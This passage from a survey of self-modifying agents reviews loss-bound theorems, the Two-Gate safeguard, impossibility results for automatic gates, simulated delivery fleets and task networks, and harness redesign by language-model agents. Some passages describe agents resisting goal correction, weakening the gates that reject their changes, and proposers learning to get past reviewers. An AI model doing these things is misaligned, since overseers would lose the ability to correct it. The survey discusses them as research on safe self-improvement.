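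An agent with a fixed program could in principle follow the same plan, working for 66 steps and then stopping. The contrast between fixed and self-modifying agents therefore depends on a definition. Tětek and colleagues define a fixed ε-optimiser as one that is within ε of the best in every situation it may meet, but they require this of the self-modifying agent only at the start. This describes the danger reasonably well, because engineers may test the first version thoroughly and never see its successors. However, the theorem does not show that self-modification would make any particular agent worse.

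### Wrong models and imperfect optimisation

An agent with wrong knowledge does not get worse in this way because it still optimises perfectly by its own standards. It never selects a successor that looks worse to it, so the theorem for perfectly rational agents applies to its mistaken view of the world. It loses as much as a fixed agent with the same mistake would. For example, suppose one action really scores 1 and another 0.98, but the agent's faulty utility function gives both 0.99. The agent may always choose the worse action and lose 0.02 at each step, as much at step 1,000 as at step 1. These losses add up to the bound of 0.2.

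Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge than for agents that optimise imperfectly. Researchers who study self-adaptive software seem to disagree, since they attribute wrong redesigns mostly to uncertainty, including errors in the runtime model. Much of the conflict arises because the theorem is about which losses self-modification can add over time, while engineers want to know why a system is performing badly now.

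In the example, the bounds on loss from wrong knowledge start out larger than the bound for imperfect optimisation. The possible loss from wrong beliefs is initially a sixth of everything attainable and 165 times the possible loss from imperfect optimisation. The optimisation bound overtakes the bound for a wrong utility function only at step 30, and the bound for wrong beliefs at step 50. If people inspect and repair a system more often than that, wrong models could well be the main problem.

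The comparison also depends on what ε means, because an ε of 0.01 does not make the two agents equally imperfect. For the optimiser, 0.01 is the total shortfall over the whole future, but for the ignorant agent it is an error that can recur in every prediction. After 50 steps, the ignorant agent's predicted probability of some sequence of observations may be off by as much as 39 percentage points. If the optimiser began with a possible loss of 1.65 rather than 0.01, its bound would reach the full 10 by step 19.

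Wrong models may also do more damage in practice than the theorem allows for. The bound assumes that the agent's beliefs are never off by more than ε, however it has modified itself. But a runtime model fits the system that agents have already observed, and a redesign can take them into conditions they have never measured. The theorem also assumes that a modification does not directly change what the agent observes, but real redesigns often do, as when the factory agents of Horling and colleagues start to exchange fewer messages. The model's error can then grow with each redesign.

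The largest losses may also be unusual. If errors in the agent's beliefs are random rather than worst-case, the guaranteed average loss in one constructed environment is about 0.11, far below the upper bound of 1.65. Tětek and colleagues did not analyse random errors of choice in this way, and they say that real agents may deteriorate much more slowly than the bound suggests. They studied the worst case to find out whether anyone could guarantee such an agent's behaviour.

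The model is pessimistic because it also assumes that the agent can turn itself into anything at any time and that nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues argue, however, that limited abilities might add up to nearly the same power over a longer period. Correction would greatly reduce the possible loss, which would stay below 0.1 if people restored the original program every 20 steps and that program was within 0.01 of the best each time. But the agent might not accept every correction, since by the earlier theorem a perfectly rational agent has reason to resist changes to its goals.

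### When a self-modifying agent can still learn

A redesign can also damage an agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that learns from examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The agent picks one rule from a family of possible rules and uses it to classify new cases. The family is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as good as the best in the family. That number may depend on the desired accuracy and confidence, but it must work for any source of examples, as long as the new cases come from the same source.

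Learnability depends on capacity, which is how flexible a family of rules is. The usual measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For example, if each rule labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree d, the family can produce any labelling of d + 1 points. A perfect fit to d + 1 examples is therefore no evidence that the rule will work on the next one, because some polynomial would have fitted any labels.

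An agent that can modify itself may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its fit. Each step may look sensible, but if the degree can rise without limit, no number of examples is enough to guarantee a good rule. Wang and colleagues prove that enough examples can guarantee a good rule if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the agent could reach through its own decisions.

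The limit has to apply to all reachable families together. A family that contains a single rule has no flexibility, but an agent that can move among enough such families can reach every possible rule. Checking each new version separately would miss this.

The theorem does not mean that every self-modifying agent will cross the line. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent would keep adding capacity by assuming that its utility function directly rewards capacity and that an enlargement that fits the data at least as well is always available. Less capacity is not always safer, since they also prove that moving to a machine with a small, fixed memory can destroy learnability, even for a problem as simple as finding the threshold that separates low numbers from high ones.

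They propose a safeguard called the Two-Gate rule, which accepts a change only if it passes two tests:

- **Validation.** The new version makes clearly fewer errors than the old one on a set of examples that neither of them used for training. The measured error rate must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is now the largest likely error of measurement and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
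- **Capacity.** All the rules in the new family belong to a larger family that people fixed in advance, with a capacity limit that suits the amount of data.

The validation test counts ε twice because measurement error may make the old version look worse than it is and the new one look better. Suppose measured error rates can be off by 3 percentage points and τ is 2 points. The new version has to beat the old one by at least 8 points in the test. As long as the measurements stay within their margin, every accepted change is a real improvement of at least 2 points. An agent that starts with 30 per cent errors, when the best available rule makes 10 per cent, can therefore accept at most ten changes.

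This safety means the rule may reject real improvements. In the example, it is certain to accept a change only if the change cuts the true error rate by 14 points or more. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many examples, and a higher capacity limit also requires more data.

People can reuse validation examples repeatedly if they fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at the results. The agent must also be unable to weaken the rule. An agent that would gain utility from a rejected change has a reason to alter the gate that rejected it, so Wang and colleagues say the gate has to be fixed, enforced from outside or protected by a further gate.

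The same researchers later applied this idea to correction by people. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that an agent can keep behaving well in tests while feedback affects it less and less. In a small experiment on artificial data, the researchers trained one learner beyond a set limit and stopped another at the limit. Both classified about 92 per cent of ordinary cases correctly. After the same corrective training, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the limited learner and by 0.44 points for the other. That difference is much smaller than the reported spread of the results (0.39 and 0.33 points), so the experiment illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it.

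The Two-Gate theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a fixed source, and its main analysis allows only one kind of self-modification at a time. An agent that revises its memory, tools and code together needs a limit on everything the combined changes make possible, which may be hard to calculate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often work far better than such worst-case theory predicts, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn well.

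### Limits of automatic gates

The Two-Gate rule measures errors on one kind of case. A gate that had to judge everything a program might ever do would face a harder limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fully automatic gate of this kind can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and nothing else.

For any given gate, the proof constructs a program that defeats it. The program runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Making the gate's decisions random does not remove the problem. Keeping the gate secret does not remove it either, although secrecy makes such a program harder to find.

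A gate can still offer half of the guarantee, since it will never accept a bad change if it rejects everything and never miss a good one if it accepts everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a more useful example. This theoretical design rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Moser and colleagues show that, in their setting, a gate of this type never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones.

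Both halves of the guarantee hold again if people limit how long each program may run and how many proposals the gate evaluates, but they then apply only to the score the gate can measure. In a ten-task version of an example by Moser and colleagues, the first program solves every task but exceeds the time limit on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to score a point but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve without the time limit has fallen from ten to five.

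A gate that judged the measured score correctly would accept every one of these updates. The loss occurs after the time limit, much as the imperfect optimiser's loss occurs after the period to which it gives much weight. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss from these updates.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves a related limit for gates that classify a long series of changes as safe or dangerous. If the permitted rate of mistaken approvals has to fall quickly enough over time, such a gate cannot meet that requirement and also keep approving useful changes indefinitely. A gate that verifies each change instead of classifying it does far better. Despite this result and that of Moser and colleagues, gates can still be useful in practice, where people can limit what agents change and examine doubtful cases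 themselves. The proof by Moser and colleagues does not cover gates that consult a person.

### From one agent to many

The limits on automatic gates also apply to groups of agents. Moser and colleagues consider a system in which one agent proposes changes, another reviews them, and a third passes messages and applies the updates. A single program could simulate all three, so a gate that is impossible for one program is also impossible for the group. The proposer can adapt to the gate by asking the reviewer, reading its comments or noting which proposals succeed. If the proposer has no way to learn how the gate decides, this particular proof no longer applies.

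The reassuring theorem about perfectly rational agents does not extend in the same way. It assumes that everything outside the agent responds to the agent's actions but not directly to its modifications. In a group with an explicit organisation, other agents can read about a change of role or rules and respond before the modified agent has done anything. The theorem also takes the agent's own predictions as given. In the two-server example, each agent that moved made the best choice according to its beliefs, but the group ended up worse off.

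The assumptions about learning also fit groups poorly. If several agents redesign themselves at once, each learns from examples whose source the others keep changing. A Two-Gate test that was valid last week may be of little use for judging the system this week.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the Two-Gate rule) is one attempt at a theory for groups. It describes a society of language-model agents that receives no information from outside. In each round, the agents produce a set of texts, and all of them then train on it. The paper defines safety as closeness to an ideal pattern of output that people would approve of.

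The argument is that rare safe behaviour can disappear by chance. Suppose one text in a thousand is a certain kind of safe reply, and the agents produce 1,000 texts per round. In about 37 per cent of rounds, no such reply appears, so nothing in the training data reinforces it. If these replies then become rarer, they are more likely to be missing from the next round, and the agents may eventually stop producing them. Because the society of agents is isolated, it also cannot get new information about what people consider safe.

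The paper's mathematics supports a weaker claim than its title, which says that safety is "always vanishing". The paper assumes that missing examples lead to lost behaviour, and its formal conclusion is only that isolated systems "typically" become less safe. A society that cannot gain information about safety might still keep the information it has. The model also pools all the agents' output, so it does not show how roles, messages or competition among them would affect the result. It no longer applies once people add examples or corrections.

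There is therefore no general theorem about whether a group of agents can redesign itself safely without people. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists as open the broader question of whether any self-modifying process can preserve a safety property when people have no influence on its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

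## Simulated delivery fleets and task networks that reorganise themselves

Because there is no general theorem, researchers have used simulations to test groups of agents that redesign themselves. They can run the same simulated day with and without a change and measure whether the change made things worse. In *Risk management for self-adapting self-organizing emergent multi-agent systems*, Hudson and Denzinger (2014) did this with a small fleet of delivery vehicles. They measured how much redesign helped on average and also looked for emergent misbehaviour, which is harmful behaviour of the whole system that cannot be seen in any single agent's rules.

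### Vehicles that follow digital signals

The fleet has two vehicles on a grid of 11 by 11 points, with a depot in the middle. Each job is to carry one full load from a pickup station to a delivery station, so a vehicle can do only one job at a time. Vehicles do not know about a job before it appears. When a job appears, its stations emit a digital signal that spreads across the grid and fades over time.

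A vehicle detects only the signals at its own location. It scores each job higher if the job is close and lower if the other vehicle has left a signal that it is already responding. The vehicle then follows the signal of the job with the best score. If it detects no jobs for a while, it drives back to the depot.

This works without a central controller and lets the vehicles respond quickly to new jobs, but it makes them travel farther than necessary. A vehicle may set off for a job that the other one reaches first, or return to the depot shortly before a job appears where it was waiting. The vehicles also tend to take jobs in the order they appear, even when another order would make the route shorter.

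### An adviser that issues exception rules

Many delivery jobs recur from day to day, and a third agent, the adviser, makes use of this. When the vehicles are back at the depot, it collects their records, reconstructs what the whole fleet did, and identifies recurring jobs by grouping those with similar places, times and loads. It does not steer the vehicles while they work.

Next, the adviser looks for the shortest way to do the recurring jobs. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. If the vehicles drove much further than this plan requires, the adviser issues exception rules, which override a vehicle's normal choice in particular circumstances. There are two kinds:

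- **Ignore rules.** The vehicle does not respond to a certain job for a set time, which leaves the job to the other vehicle.
- **Pro-active rules.** When one job appears, the vehicle drives to the pickup station of another job that it expects to appear later, and waits there up to a time limit.

Denzinger points out on a project page that ignore rules have very little influence on an agent's flexibility, while pro-active rules can reduce it considerably.

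The adviser belongs to the system, so each rule it issues is a redesign decision by the system itself. The original adviser issued untested rules to address one difference between the plan and the vehicles' behaviour, observed the result in operation, then moved on to the next difference. Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2011) describe two weaknesses of this approach in *Dependable Risk-Aware Efficiency Improvement for Self-Organizing Emergent Systems*. A bad rule stays in force until the next consultation, and the adviser can build up many rules that suit only the jobs they were made for.

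### Average gains and worst cases

Hudson and Denzinger tested the adviser with four, six or eight recurring jobs a day and up to half as many unexpected ones, which gave 12 combinations. They tested each combination with unexpected jobs from a fixed set that the adviser could learn about, and again with completely random ones. For each of the resulting 24 settings, they simulated 50 run sequences of 30 days. For the first five days, the adviser only collected records, and after that it could issue rules.

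The results are averages over the last 25 days of each sequence. Improvement is the distance saved, divided by the length of the estimated best plan:

improvement = (distance without advice − distance with advice) / best distance.

If the best plan takes 50 units and advice cuts the distance from 75 to 60, the improvement is 30 per cent.

The adviser improved average efficiency in every setting, from 5.17 per cent with eight recurring and four random jobs to 26.90 per cent with only four recurring jobs. But in 20 of the 24 settings, at least one of the 50 sequences was worse with advice than without it. In the worst sequences of the two series, the advised vehicles drove an extra 18.81 and 23.85 per cent of the best plan's distance.

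Neither of these sequences had unexpected jobs, which should be the easiest case for the adviser. One probable reason is that every day is then the same, so a bad set of rules does the same harm each day, with no better days to offset it. In addition, the adviser's measure of success counts the distance needed to complete jobs but not the distance a vehicle drives towards a job before giving it up. A rule can therefore score well while causing more wasted trips.

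Randomly generated jobs are unlikely to reveal the worst cases, so Hudson and Denzinger also searched for them. They started with 25 random days and simulated each one with and without advice. The search then combined and altered the days on which advice did the most harm, and repeated this for 100 generations. Five searches with four recurring jobs found days on which the vehicles drove further than the best plan required, by about 28 per cent without advice and about 125 per cent with it. With six recurring jobs, advice raised the average excess from 28 to 50 per cent. On the worst day of all, advice tripled the distance driven, from 25 to 276 per cent above the best plan.

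Hudson and colleagues had already found that a single rule could raise the distance from 44.63 to 68.43 on a slightly smaller grid. They also searched for days on which advice helped, and found some where it cut the distance by about two thirds, in one case from 104.95 to 30.97. These searches show how much good or harm the rules can do, but not how often a real fleet would have such days.

### How two unexpected jobs made good rules harmful

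Hudson and Denzinger work through one case in detail. Six jobs, A to F, recur every day. Without advice, the two vehicles drive 76.18 units in total, while the best plan takes 50.38. The adviser issues four rules:

1. When job A appears, vehicle 1 goes to the pickup station of job C.
2. When job C appears, vehicle 1 goes to the pickup station of job E.
3. When job D appears, vehicle 1 goes to the pickup station of job F.
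4. Vehicle 2 ignores job D.

With these rules, the distance falls to 60.87. Then one day two unexpected jobs appear, A* and G. A* has the same pickup station as A and appears just before it, but its load goes elsewhere. G is in a different part of the grid.

Vehicle 1 takes A*, so vehicle 2 takes A and then continues to C. But vehicle 1 has also detected job A, which triggers its first rule. After delivering A*, it drives to C's pickup station, finds that vehicle 2 has already taken the load, and only then goes to B. Vehicle 2 has also driven most of the way to B, because vehicle 1 was late in leaving signals there. Vehicle 1 next follows its second rule towards E, but vehicle 2 gets that job too. Vehicle 1 also loses job F because of its delays.

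The table compares the distances on the two days.

| Rules in force | Six usual jobs | With two unexpected jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 91.60 |
| All four | 60.87 | 128.95 |
| All except the first | 62.28 | 89.60 |
| Estimated best plan | 50.38 | 67.11 |

The first rule works as long as the same vehicle detects and delivers job A. Once that changes, one wasted trip delays vehicle 1, misleads vehicle 2 and makes the later rules useless. Nobody could have found this failure by reading the four rules one at a time.

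The first rule was also worth little. It saves 1.41 units on a usual day and loses 39.36 on the bad one, so it is worth using only if fewer than about one day in 29 is like the bad one. The four rules together are more robust. They save 15.31 units on a usual day and lose 37.36 on the bad one, so they are better than no advice unless more than about 29 per cent of days are like the bad one. A system could therefore keep a harmful rule for a long time because the full set is still a clear improvement.

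### The risk-aware adviser

Hudson and Denzinger's improved version, the risk-aware adviser, tests rules before issuing them. It uses a simulation test to check average performance and a worst-case test to check for rare but severe losses.

In the simulation test, the adviser generates many possible days from the recurring jobs and the unexpected ones it has on record. It simulates each day with and without the proposed rules, and adds the rules that reduce the average distance most. It then looks for further rules and stops when none of them helps. The number of days it needs is

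n = z²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the spread of the results, δ is the permitted error and z depends on the desired confidence. Hudson and Denzinger used 95 per cent confidence (z = 1.96) and an error of 1 percentage point, and estimated σ as a quarter of the range of the results. If results range over 40 points, σ is 10 and the adviser has to simulate about 385 days.

The table compares the two advisers in four of the 24 settings when the risk-aware adviser used only the simulation test. "Worst" is the lowest result from the 50 sequences, and all figures are percentage improvements.

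| Jobs per day | Original: average | Original: worst | Risk-aware: average | Risk-aware: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 recurring (first series) | 26.90 | −18.81 | 23.62 | 0.00 |
| 6 recurring (second series) | 24.59 | −23.85 | 28.85 | 0.00 |
| 8 recurring, 3 from a known set | 12.04 | −11.10 | 17.63 | 1.34 |
| 8 recurring, 4 random | 5.17 | −1.37 | 12.89 | 2.60 |

The risk-aware adviser never did worse than no advice across the 24 settings. It also had a higher average than the original adviser in all but the two settings where the only jobs were four recurring ones. There it was about 3 points behind, which could easily be due to chance. But the original adviser may have a real advantage in those settings, because its many additional rules also happen to prevent wasted trips and do less harm when the jobs never change.

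The risk-aware adviser did better even when the unexpected jobs were random and it could not predict them. Hudson and Denzinger attribute this to its issuing fewer rules, which left the vehicles freer to respond. On the days that had raised the original adviser's inefficiency from 28 to 125 per cent, the new one brought it down to 22 per cent, often by issuing no rules at all. Ten searches, all limited to recurring jobs, looked for a day that the risk-aware adviser's advice made worse and found none.

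However, the simulation test covers only days that resemble the past. Hudson and Denzinger also consider an opponent who wants the fleet to fail, such as a rival company that times its orders to lower a delivery firm's value before buying it. They let the adviser adapt to one day and then searched for a different day on which its rules would do the most damage. The table shows the average percentage by which the distance travelled exceeded that of the best plan. Each row covers ten such days, five from searches against each adviser.

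| What the search could choose | No advice | Original adviser | Risk-aware adviser, simulation test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 jobs | 66 | 187 | 190 |
| All 6 jobs | 47 | 105 | 88 |
| 2 jobs in addition to 4 recurring ones | 49 | 111 | 99 |
| 2 jobs in addition to 6 recurring ones | 28 | 63 | 63 |

On such days, the risk-aware adviser issued fewer rules than the original but was hardly safer. Two well-chosen orders were enough to double the excess distance.

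The worst-case test is meant to close this gap. Before issuing a rule, the adviser runs ten searches for days on which the rule would do serious harm. For efficiency, the searches favour jobs that resemble the rule's trigger, as A* resembled A. If the worst loss exceeds a limit, the adviser drops the rule.

Hudson and Denzinger tried both tests together on only two cases. One was the six-job example, where the adviser rejected the first rule and kept the other three. This turned a 56-point loss on the bad day into a 2-point gain over no advice, and reduced the improvement on the usual day from 30 points to 27.

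The worst-case test helped less in the other case, where the search had been free to choose all six jobs. With the simulation test alone, advice caused a loss of 91 points on the bad day. Adding the worst-case test reduced this loss to 53 points, but also reduced the improvement on the usual day from 24 to 18 points. The remaining loss was within the adviser's limit, which allowed losses of up to 100 per cent of the best distance. A stricter limit might have prevented more of the loss, but would probably also have ruled out more of the useful advice.

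These two cases show that the method can work, but they don't fairly test how well it would find unknown dangers, because Hudson and Denzinger already knew of a damaging day in each case and set the limits just below the inefficiency they had seen on it. The worst-case test is also slow. Running both tests took about 44 hours on a desktop computer, compared with a few minutes for the simulation test alone and less than a minute for the original adviser. Hudson and Denzinger suggest using the full procedure weekly, monthly or even yearly, which makes sense only if the recurring jobs stay the same for that long.

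### Agents that change their working relations

The adviser sees the records of the whole fleet. *Decentralised Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organisations*, by Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, describes a system in which no agent has such a view. The agents offer different services and handle tasks with several steps, each requiring a particular service. An agent that completes a step must either do the next ones itself or find other agents to do them. It tries its subordinates first, then its peers, and hands a step back to a superior only as a last resort.

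These working relations make it easier to find help, but each one also uses up computing capacity, because an agent has to look through its relations whenever it passes on work. The agents therefore have to decide which relations are worth keeping. The earlier *Self-Organising Agent Organisations* (Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, 2009) gives a simple example. Agent X keeps sending queries to agent Y, which passes them all to agent Z. If X and Z set up a direct relation, they save Y's time and X gets answers faster. X and Y may then no longer need their relation.

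Two agents decide together whether to change their relation. They use their records to estimate what would have happened if the new relation had existed all along, and add up five effects:

value = change for X + change for Z + change for other agents + change in message costs + cost of reorganising.

The agents count savings as positive and extra load or cost as negative. Suppose X passed on 200 steps over 1,000 time units and was overloaded for 250 of those time units. Looking through one more relation takes 0.5 units of computing per step, and X counts this only for the share of time when it was overloaded. The change for X is −0.5 × 200 × 250/1,000 = −25. The agents set up the new relation if it would have saved Y and the message system more than the total of X's 25, Z's extra load and the cost of the change. Leaving things as they are always has a value of 0, so they make a change only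 if they expect a net gain.

Kota and colleagues compared this method with several others and ran 1,000 simulations for each data point, mostly with up to 25 agents. They measured profit, which is the reward for completed tasks, reduced for delays, minus the costs of messages and reorganisation. The comparison methods were:

- **Central.** Every agent can consult a complete, up-to-date list of all agents' services and workloads at no cost. This is an ideal that no real system could reach, and its profit counts as 100 per cent.
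- **Random.** The agents change relations at random, about as often as under the new method.
- **Token.** Agents that want new links send out messages that wander through the network until they find a suitable partner. Kota and colleagues adapted this from the most relevant earlier method and tested it in two versions.

The new method reached about 80 per cent of the central method's profit on average, about 20 points more than random change and 40 more than the token methods. Its advantage over random change shrank from 40 points to 10 as the agents became more alike, because it matters less whom an agent asks for help when most agents can do most jobs.

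### Why local redesign worked

Kota and colleagues' agents had much less information than the adviser, but they had enough. When an agent passes on a step, it later learns which agents handled that step along the way, so it can work out how much effort a shortcut would have saved, even if it knows nothing about the rest of the organisation.

The agents also shared a goal. In the example with ten agents and two servers, each agent ignored the effect of its choice on the others. Here both partners have to agree to a change, and their estimate includes the load on third parties. A mistake also does fairly little harm. A relation affects whom an agent asks for help, but an agent that cannot help can pass the work on, and the two partners can end the relation later. An exception rule, by contrast, can send a vehicle across the grid for a job that is no longer there.

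Two further features were essential, and the first limits how much agents think about redesign. An agent normally reconsiders a few randomly chosen relations at a time and uses more capacity for this when it has little other work. When agents instead reconsidered every relation at every step, they had too little capacity left for their tasks. Profit fell below zero once each evaluation used enough computation, even though the agents reasoned about each change in the same way.

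The other feature limits the influence of old records. The table shows average profit as a percentage of the central method's profit when agents gradually gained or lost services and the tasks had little in common.

| Method | Agents gain services | Agents lose services |
|---|---|---|
| New method, recent history counts more | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| New method, all history counts equally | 88.7 | 77.9 |
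| Random changes | 76.2 | 72.4 |
| Token method (better version) | 58.6 | 50.2 |

If an agent loses a service, its partners' records still show it as useful, so they keep relations that no longer help. Giving old records less weight recovered about 10 points. When agents gain services instead, the old relations remain valid, and the difference was only about 5 points.

Newcomers cause the opposite problem because other agents have no records about them. Kota and colleagues therefore added a rule for overloaded agents. Each one finds the most common service in its backlog that none of its subordinates can provide, then takes on a randomly chosen agent that offers it. In one test where agents joined, left and gained services, average profit was 92.9 per cent with this rule and 79.1 per cent without it.

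Kota and colleagues did not test a fixed organisation, so their results do not show whether the agents did better than if they had kept their original one. The random method keeps changing the organisation without any reason, so a method can beat it and still be worse than no change.

The published figures are also averages, which can hide bad runs. The original delivery adviser would look like a clear success if Hudson and Denzinger had reported only averages. In one of Kota and colleagues' tests, where agents lost services and faced similar tasks, the new method reached 78.8 per cent with a margin of error of about 1 point. With 1,000 runs, that margin implies a standard deviation of about 16 points between runs. Some runs must have been far below the average, but the paper does not report how far, or whether redesign was the cause.

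### What small simulations can and cannot show

A simulation can prove that a failure is possible and identify its cause. When Hudson and Denzinger removed one rule and ran the same day again, the distance fell from 128.95 to 89.60. In a real fleet, nobody could repeat the day, so the manager might well blame the unusual orders instead of the rule.

Simulations are much less informative about how often failures happen. The risk-aware adviser had no losses in 50 sequences per setting, but this would not be surprising even if about 6 per cent of sequences led to a loss. Each result is also an average over 25 days, so a positive result may include days on which advice did harm. And the jobs were random, whereas real orders follow patterns that could make a damaging combination more or less likely.

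The adviser also had the advantage of an essentially correct runtime model, because it tested its rules by simulating the same vehicles and grid used in the experiment to evaluate it. In practice, an adviser's model would leave out things such as traffic and breakdowns, so the adviser could approve a rule that fails on the road or reject one that would have worked.

The simulated systems were also small. Hudson and Denzinger used two vehicles and at most 12 jobs, because their search has to simulate the fleet thousands of times. Kota and colleagues found similar trends with up to 100 agents, but their measure of profit doesn't account for the quality of the work or for limits on memory and network capacity. They say the method still needs testing in real systems.

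Some evidence suggests that the adviser can work on a larger, more realistic problem. In *An Advisor Concept for Distributed Self-organizing Systems Acting in Highly Connected Environments*, Grosselfinger, Denzinger and Bauer (2013) applied it to a simulation of a small North American city's real water network. Because each agent's actions can affect the whole network, the adviser issued rules to groups of agents, whose members signal to one another when the rules should apply. The adviser cut energy use by 1 to 21 per cent and saved an average of 5,000 dollars a day, although water demand was again randomly generated.

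A larger system may also have several mechanisms changing it at once. Sanderson (2013), in *Adaptation strategies for self-organising electronic institutions*, warns that in open systems, a mechanism that works well alone may work badly or not at all when combined with others. Neither the delivery fleet nor the task network tests this, since each has only one method of redesign.

None of these experiments compares the agents with a human designer. The best plan for the vehicles requires knowing every job in advance, and the central method for the task network requires information about every agent instantly and without overhead. An engineer has neither kind of information, so an agent that falls short of these ideals may still do better than a person would. The delivery experiments do compare redesign with no change, and they show that a system can gain from redesign on average while some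 of its decisions leave it much worse off.

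## Language-model agents that redesign themselves, compared with human-built designs

Unlike the simulated fleet and task network, language-model agents usually have a human-built design as a baseline. Their redesign starts from a harness that people wrote, and researchers can run the old and new versions on the same tasks. In most of the experiments below, the language model stays fixed and only the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it change.

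### How an agent redesigns its harness

Xiaobo Wang, Zimu Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, break the process into steps that many current methods share:

1. Choose an existing version to improve, beginning with the seed.
2. Run it on practice tasks and record what it does.
3. Diagnose the failures.
4. Propose an edit to the harness.
5. Evaluate the edited version.
6. Keep or reject it, then start again.

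The way language-model agents redesign themselves is close to the older loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with a language model doing the analysis and planning. In Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), for example, a debugging agent reads the record of each failed task and reports what went wrong. The redesigning agent then makes one change and notes which tasks it expects the change to fix and which behaviour the change may put at risk.

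The methods differ in how strictly they screen new versions. AHE always continues from the newest valid version, even if its score has fallen. A-Evolve keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the one it came from.

A recent method called HyperAgents lets an agent edit both its harness and parts of the procedure that redesigns it. Earlier systems edited less of the agent. DSPy tuned the prompts and examples inside programs that call language models. Promptbreeder evolved both prompts and the instructions for changing them. In ADAS, one agent wrote the code of others. STOP revised the program that makes the improvements, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own coding agent.

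### Redesign compared with repeated attempts

Redesign takes a lot of computing, which the agent could instead spend on more attempts at its tasks. Yike Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies had not compared these two uses of computing. Those studies had also tested the final harness on the same tasks that guided its redesign.

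The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. The seed was a minimal harness with one tool, for running commands. Each method had a budget of five rounds:

- **Repeated sampling.** The agent makes five separate attempts with the seed and picks the one it judges best.
- **Repeated revision.** The agent makes an attempt with the seed, then reads its record and tries again.
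- **General redesign.** The agent revises a single harness for the whole set of tasks, using AHE.
- **Redesign for each task.** The agent revises the harness separately for every task.

In the first experiment, the agents could not see the test cases used to check whether a task was solved. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
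|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Repeated sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Repeated revision | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| General redesign | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Redesign for each task | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

General redesign did slightly worse on average than leaving the seed unchanged, and clearly worse than repeated sampling. Part of this could be chance, since a second measurement of the same seed gave 56.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini instead of 59.4, so a difference of 0.8 points in the average means little. GPT-5.4's fall from 75.3 to 69.7 is harder to explain by chance. Yike Wang and colleagues attribute it to the lack of reliable feedback, because the agent had only its own opinion of its work to guide the redesign.

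A second experiment let the agents see whether each attempt passed the test cases. Repeated sampling then solved 82.0 per cent of tasks on average and general redesign 69.7 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the seed. These figures exaggerate the gap between repeated sampling and redesign, because repeated sampling gets credit if any of five attempts passes, while the figure for redesign counts single attempts. When redesign is scored the same way, it reaches 79.0 per cent, and with GPT-5.4 it slightly outperforms repeated sampling, by 89.3 per cent to 87.1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying several times.

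Redesign could still be worthwhile because it has a one-time cost and the improved harness can be used for any number of later tasks, whereas repeated sampling costs five times as much on every task. But the new harness must also work better on tasks that were not used to redesign it. To check this, the researchers used 45 tasks for the redesign and 10 to choose the best version, then tested that version on the remaining 34. The average stayed at 63.2 per cent. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, each a difference of about one attempt out of 68. A test this small could easily miss a real gain or loss of a few points.

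Other evidence on new tasks is mixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank or vanished outside the practice tasks. *Raven* (2026), however, reports that a redesign system called HarnessBank improved results on new tasks in all seven benchmarks tested with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B.

The result may be flat partly because a better harness can do little to raise scores on Terminal-Bench. Yike Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic prompt and a command tool are enough for most tasks that the models can solve at all. Comparisons of human-built harnesses fit this explanation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from coding tests in which the older model GPT-4o solved between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent of problems, depending on its harness. The much stronger Claude Opus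 4.5 solved 76.8 per cent with a harness of roughly 100 lines and 77.6 per cent with a far more elaborate one.

### Redesign during long games

Yike Wang and colleagues then tested redesign in long games, where the harness matters more. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human. The agent started with a well-engineered harness for such games and could revise its memory, instructions and tools at any point while playing. It had a budget of 2,000 actions per game.

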